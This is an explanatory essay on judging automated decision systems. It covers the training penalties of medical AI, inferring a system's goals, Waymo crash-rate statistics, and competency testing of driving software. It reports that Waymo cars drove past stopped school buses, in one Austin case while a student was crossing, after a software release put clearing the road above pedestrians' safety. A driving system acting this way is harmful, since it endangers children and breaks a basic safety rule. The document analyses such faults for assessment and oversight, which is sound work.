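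In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) trained a leading neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it several times with different loss functions, the formulas that set the penalty for each kind of error. If the network simply learned whatever minimised its penalties within fixed limits, its results should have met the condition for capacity-constrained learning, but they departed from it systematically. The penalties changed what the network learned in the way they might for a person who finds learning effortful and tries harder when more is at stake. This comparison describes the pattern in the results and does not mean that the network was saving effort.

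The finding matters to an assessor because developers often set training penalties to match how serious doctors consider each type of error. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) found that this practice backfired in both applications studied, and that a different loss function would have worked better. One alternative is to train a network with equal penalties for both errors and use the doctors' judgement only afterwards, to set the cut-off. An assessor could therefore ask the manufacturer to train a few versions with different penalties and compare them, weighting each error as the hospital does. If another version does better on the same computer, the one for sale is not bounded-optimal, even if its choices pass the simpler consistency test.

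### Odd goals and poor reasoning

Suppose 4 percent of the patients a tool flags are ill, compared with 30 percent of those it doesn't flag. These choices would be rational only if a miss were both at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm and at most 2.3 times as bad, which is impossible. This suggests that the tool reasons badly, but the same choices would be rational for a tool whose goal was to treat healthy people and leave sick ones untreated.

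Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this objection in general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Any explanation of behaviour combines a goal with a way of pursuing it, and for any goal, some way of reasoning, however strange, would produce the behaviour. They showed that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any other. One is that the agent reasons perfectly towards the goal of doing exactly what it did. Another is that it has the opposite of a sensible goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it. Observers therefore have to assume something about the agent's goals or its reasoning, and more observations of its behaviour cannot replace that assumption.

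A less extreme case is more likely in practice. One tool estimates the odds of disease correctly and treats a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Another estimates the odds at a tenth of their true value and treats a miss as 100 times as bad. The two errors cancel, so both tools flag the same patients.

An assessor does not need to infer a system's goal from its choices if somebody has stated that goal in advance. If a hospital has decided that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the assessor can check whether the tool's choices serve that goal. A tool that fails this check is unfit for the hospital, whether the fault is in how it weighs the two errors or in its probabilities.

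The stated goal has to be specific enough to determine a choice, and the manufacturer or regulator has to set it before seeing the results. If they set it afterwards, they could pick a cost ratio that the system happens to satisfy.

Engineers can't tell what to repair from the goal alone, however precise it is. If the manufacturer corrected only the odds in the tool that puts them ten times too low, the tool would act as if a miss were 100 times as bad and would flag far more patients. To find both errors, the engineers would have to look at the probabilities and error penalties inside the software.

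### Crash rates in four cities

The most familiar use of many decisions is to count how often they end in a crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares how often driverless Waymo cars and human drivers crashed in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation that car insurers support.

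The main difficulty is that companies have had to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't tell the police about real crashes. The researchers reduced 1,692 company reports to 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving, and two that lacked a usable description, which left 736. For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the publicity a robotaxi attracts. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars.

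Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The last column of the table shows how far each city's result could differ from the true value by chance, given the number of Waymo crashes.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
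| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −87% to +274% |

The Austin figure is too uncertain to be informative because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. The difference between Phoenix and San Francisco is too large for chance to explain easily. Waymo's cars crashed more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix, while human drivers in San Francisco crashed about half as often as those in Phoenix. Waymo also drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than human drivers did, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove barely changes the overall result. Waymo's crash rate is then 67 percent lower than the human rate, instead of 68 percent.

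Some of the difference between the cities may come from differences in the data. Police in Arizona record crashes with damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which may raise the human rate in Phoenix. The human figures for San Francisco also cover Oakland and other nearby places, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging crashes from short and often redacted descriptions is subjective. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the results do not cover other companies. They also may not hold in cities that Waymo enters later. Injury crashes were 81 percent less frequent, but nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. The human rate also includes crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. The study is good evidence that these cars crashed less often than the average driver, but not that they matched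 a competent and careful one.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

None of Waymo's driverless cars had a fatal crash in the study, but they had driven only 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of having none.

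The rule of three is a quick way to calculate how many miles are enough. If an event has not happened in *n* miles, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3 in *n*. Showing that a fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers therefore takes at least three times 45 million miles, or 135 million, and more if a fatal crash happens.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
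|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |

These are the best cases, since even a much safer fleet will usually have a few fatal crashes by chance. A fleet whose true rate of fatal crashes was half the human rate would need to drive about 900 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it was safer at all.

Waymo's driverless mileage in these cities more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, so totals like these are achievable. But the calculation is valid only if the fleet's risk stays the same throughout, and the company keeps changing the software. A new release could introduce a fault that could not have shown up in the earlier miles.

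A low total is also weak evidence about particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, and the cars' rate of such crashes was 19 percent higher than the human rate, with a plausible range from 62 percent lower to nearly four times as high. With only three crashes, there is no evidence that the cars are worse around cyclists, though the 68 percent figure is not much evidence that they are better.

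Some bad decisions don't affect the crash rate, because a car can break an important safety rule hundreds of times before anyone is in its way.

### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing for such buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Claims Journal reported that in one Austin case, the car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

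Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers file for a recall. The company had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In mid-September it widely deployed a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road.

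Each part of this behaviour makes some sense on its own, since a car blocking a bus should usually move. But the prediction was wrong, and the software gave more weight to not obstructing the bus than to the children who might be crossing. Waymo changed its software so that moving out of the way no longer took precedence over staying still for a bus with its signals on. It installed the new software between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December.

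Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions, so a study of crash rates would not have revealed it, however many miles the study covered.

The incidents continued after the update. The Austin district told Waymo in a letter of 20 November that five of the 19 happened after the company said it had fixed the software, according to The Washington Times. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update, which took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. But the district had counted 24 violations by 20 January 2026, according to STN, a trade publication on school transport.

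One of the later incidents seems to have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that met a bus picking up children in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

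The agent made a mistake, but the car's decision still needs assessing because the car also had information from its own sensors. If the software had put the chance of active signals at 90 percent, and remote agents give the wrong answer 2 percent of the time, the chance after a "No" would still be about 16 percent. That is far too high to justify driving past a bus that may be loading children. These figures are invented, and the real ones might support the car's decision. An investigator would need to know what probability the car had assigned before it asked, and how often agents answer similar questions correctly.

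Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. The car's decision might be excusable by the standard of the average human driver, but a competent and careful driver would have waited.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. The agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March.

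NHTSA has not concluded that the remedy failed, and the fact that most incidents came after the fix doesn't prove that it did. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and the period since the fix has been much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 24 in the next eight months of school. More than half would have come after the fix, although the monthly number fell from 10 to 3. To judge the remedy, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the fix. The later incidents do show that the update did not end the behaviour.

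Repeated incidents can establish a fault that one incident only suggests. Suppose the probability of a fault is initially 1 percent, and each incident is 10 times as likely with a fault as without one. The first incident raises the probability to only 9 percent, but a second raises it to 50 percent and a third to 91 percent. These figures assume that the incidents are independent evidence. Three cars that passed the same bus because its lights were broken would count for little more than one. The assessor also has to allow for the size of the fleet, since even good software will make a few mistakes in a million encounters.

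Hindsight is also less of a problem when incidents recur. After the first incident, Waymo could argue that nobody had foreseen how two features would interact. By January it had a recall, a dozen citations and letters from a school district, so it knew there was a risk of another violation. Austin had asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours, and in November NHTSA asked whether the company had done so or planned to. An assessor can judge Waymo's response to Austin's request by what the company knew at the time.

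However, the repeated incidents may have had different causes. A car could pass a stopped school bus because of a wrong prediction, a wrong priority or a wrong answer from a remote agent, and an update that fixes one of these might not fix the others. Investigators should sort the incidents by cause before judging the update. If most of the later incidents came from remote agents' answers, Waymo may have fixed the original fault and still have an unsafe way of handling school buses.

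### Grading each competency separately

An assessor can test a driving system without waiting for incidents to accumulate on public roads. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, at the University of Michigan without using its internal workings. The researchers expected it to perform less well than commercial systems such as Waymo's.

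Part of the assessment resembles a driving test with 14 competencies, such as responding to a car that cuts in or turning left across traffic. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic. They graded each possible test case by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared that with how hard people brake when somebody cuts in.

| Grade | Braking needed, compared with human drivers in cut-ins |
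|---|---|
| Trivial | Gentler than in most cut-ins |
| Low | Within the ordinary range |
| Medium | Among the hardest 10 percent, but not the hardest 1 percent |
| High | Among the hardest 1 percent |
| Infeasible | Harder than any in the data |

The test uses only the low, medium and high grades, with more cases from the high grade. It therefore doesn't reward a system for easy cases or fail it for cases that no observed driver could have managed. The system must complete every case three times without a collision to pass a competency, and must pass every competency to pass the test.

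"Infeasible" here means beyond what the researchers observed people do, so a machine that reacts faster might still avoid some of these collisions. The grade also depends on the gap and the difference in speed when the other car moves over, so, like Waymo's NIEON model, it does not account for any caution before the conflict.

In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. The table shows some of the results.

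| Competency | Cases | Share ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian or cyclist at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian or cyclist away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% | Fail |
| Oncoming car crossing into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |

A single score for pedestrians would have hidden the difference between the two crosswalk results. That difference matters because the woman Uber's car killed in Tempe was also crossing away from a crosswalk. A developer can use the separate results to see what to repair, and a regulator could use them to restrict where the system may drive.

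A pass with zero collisions is weaker evidence than it might seem. By the rule of three, a system with no collisions in 50 cases could still have a true failure rate of up to 6 percent in cases of similar difficulty.

Liu and colleagues also recorded how cautiously the system drove. It passed the cut-in test partly by overreacting, which it did in 81 percent of cases. An assessor who counted only collisions would miss these overreactions.

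The other part of the assessment estimates a crash rate for whole journeys. Because crashes are rare, the simulator makes other drivers behave dangerously much more often than they really do, then corrects for this. For example, if it makes a certain dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as common, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. Autoware had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. This method needs far fewer miles than driving on real roads, but its accuracy depends on the simulator's estimate of how often people make each dangerous manoeuvre.

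The journeys also revealed problems that nobody had written a test for. Autoware sometimes stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

The list of competencies is designed to be extended, and stopping for a school bus would be an obvious addition. But it would need a different criterion for passing, because the test counts only collisions as failures. A car that drove past a bus while children were boarding, and hit nobody, would pass.
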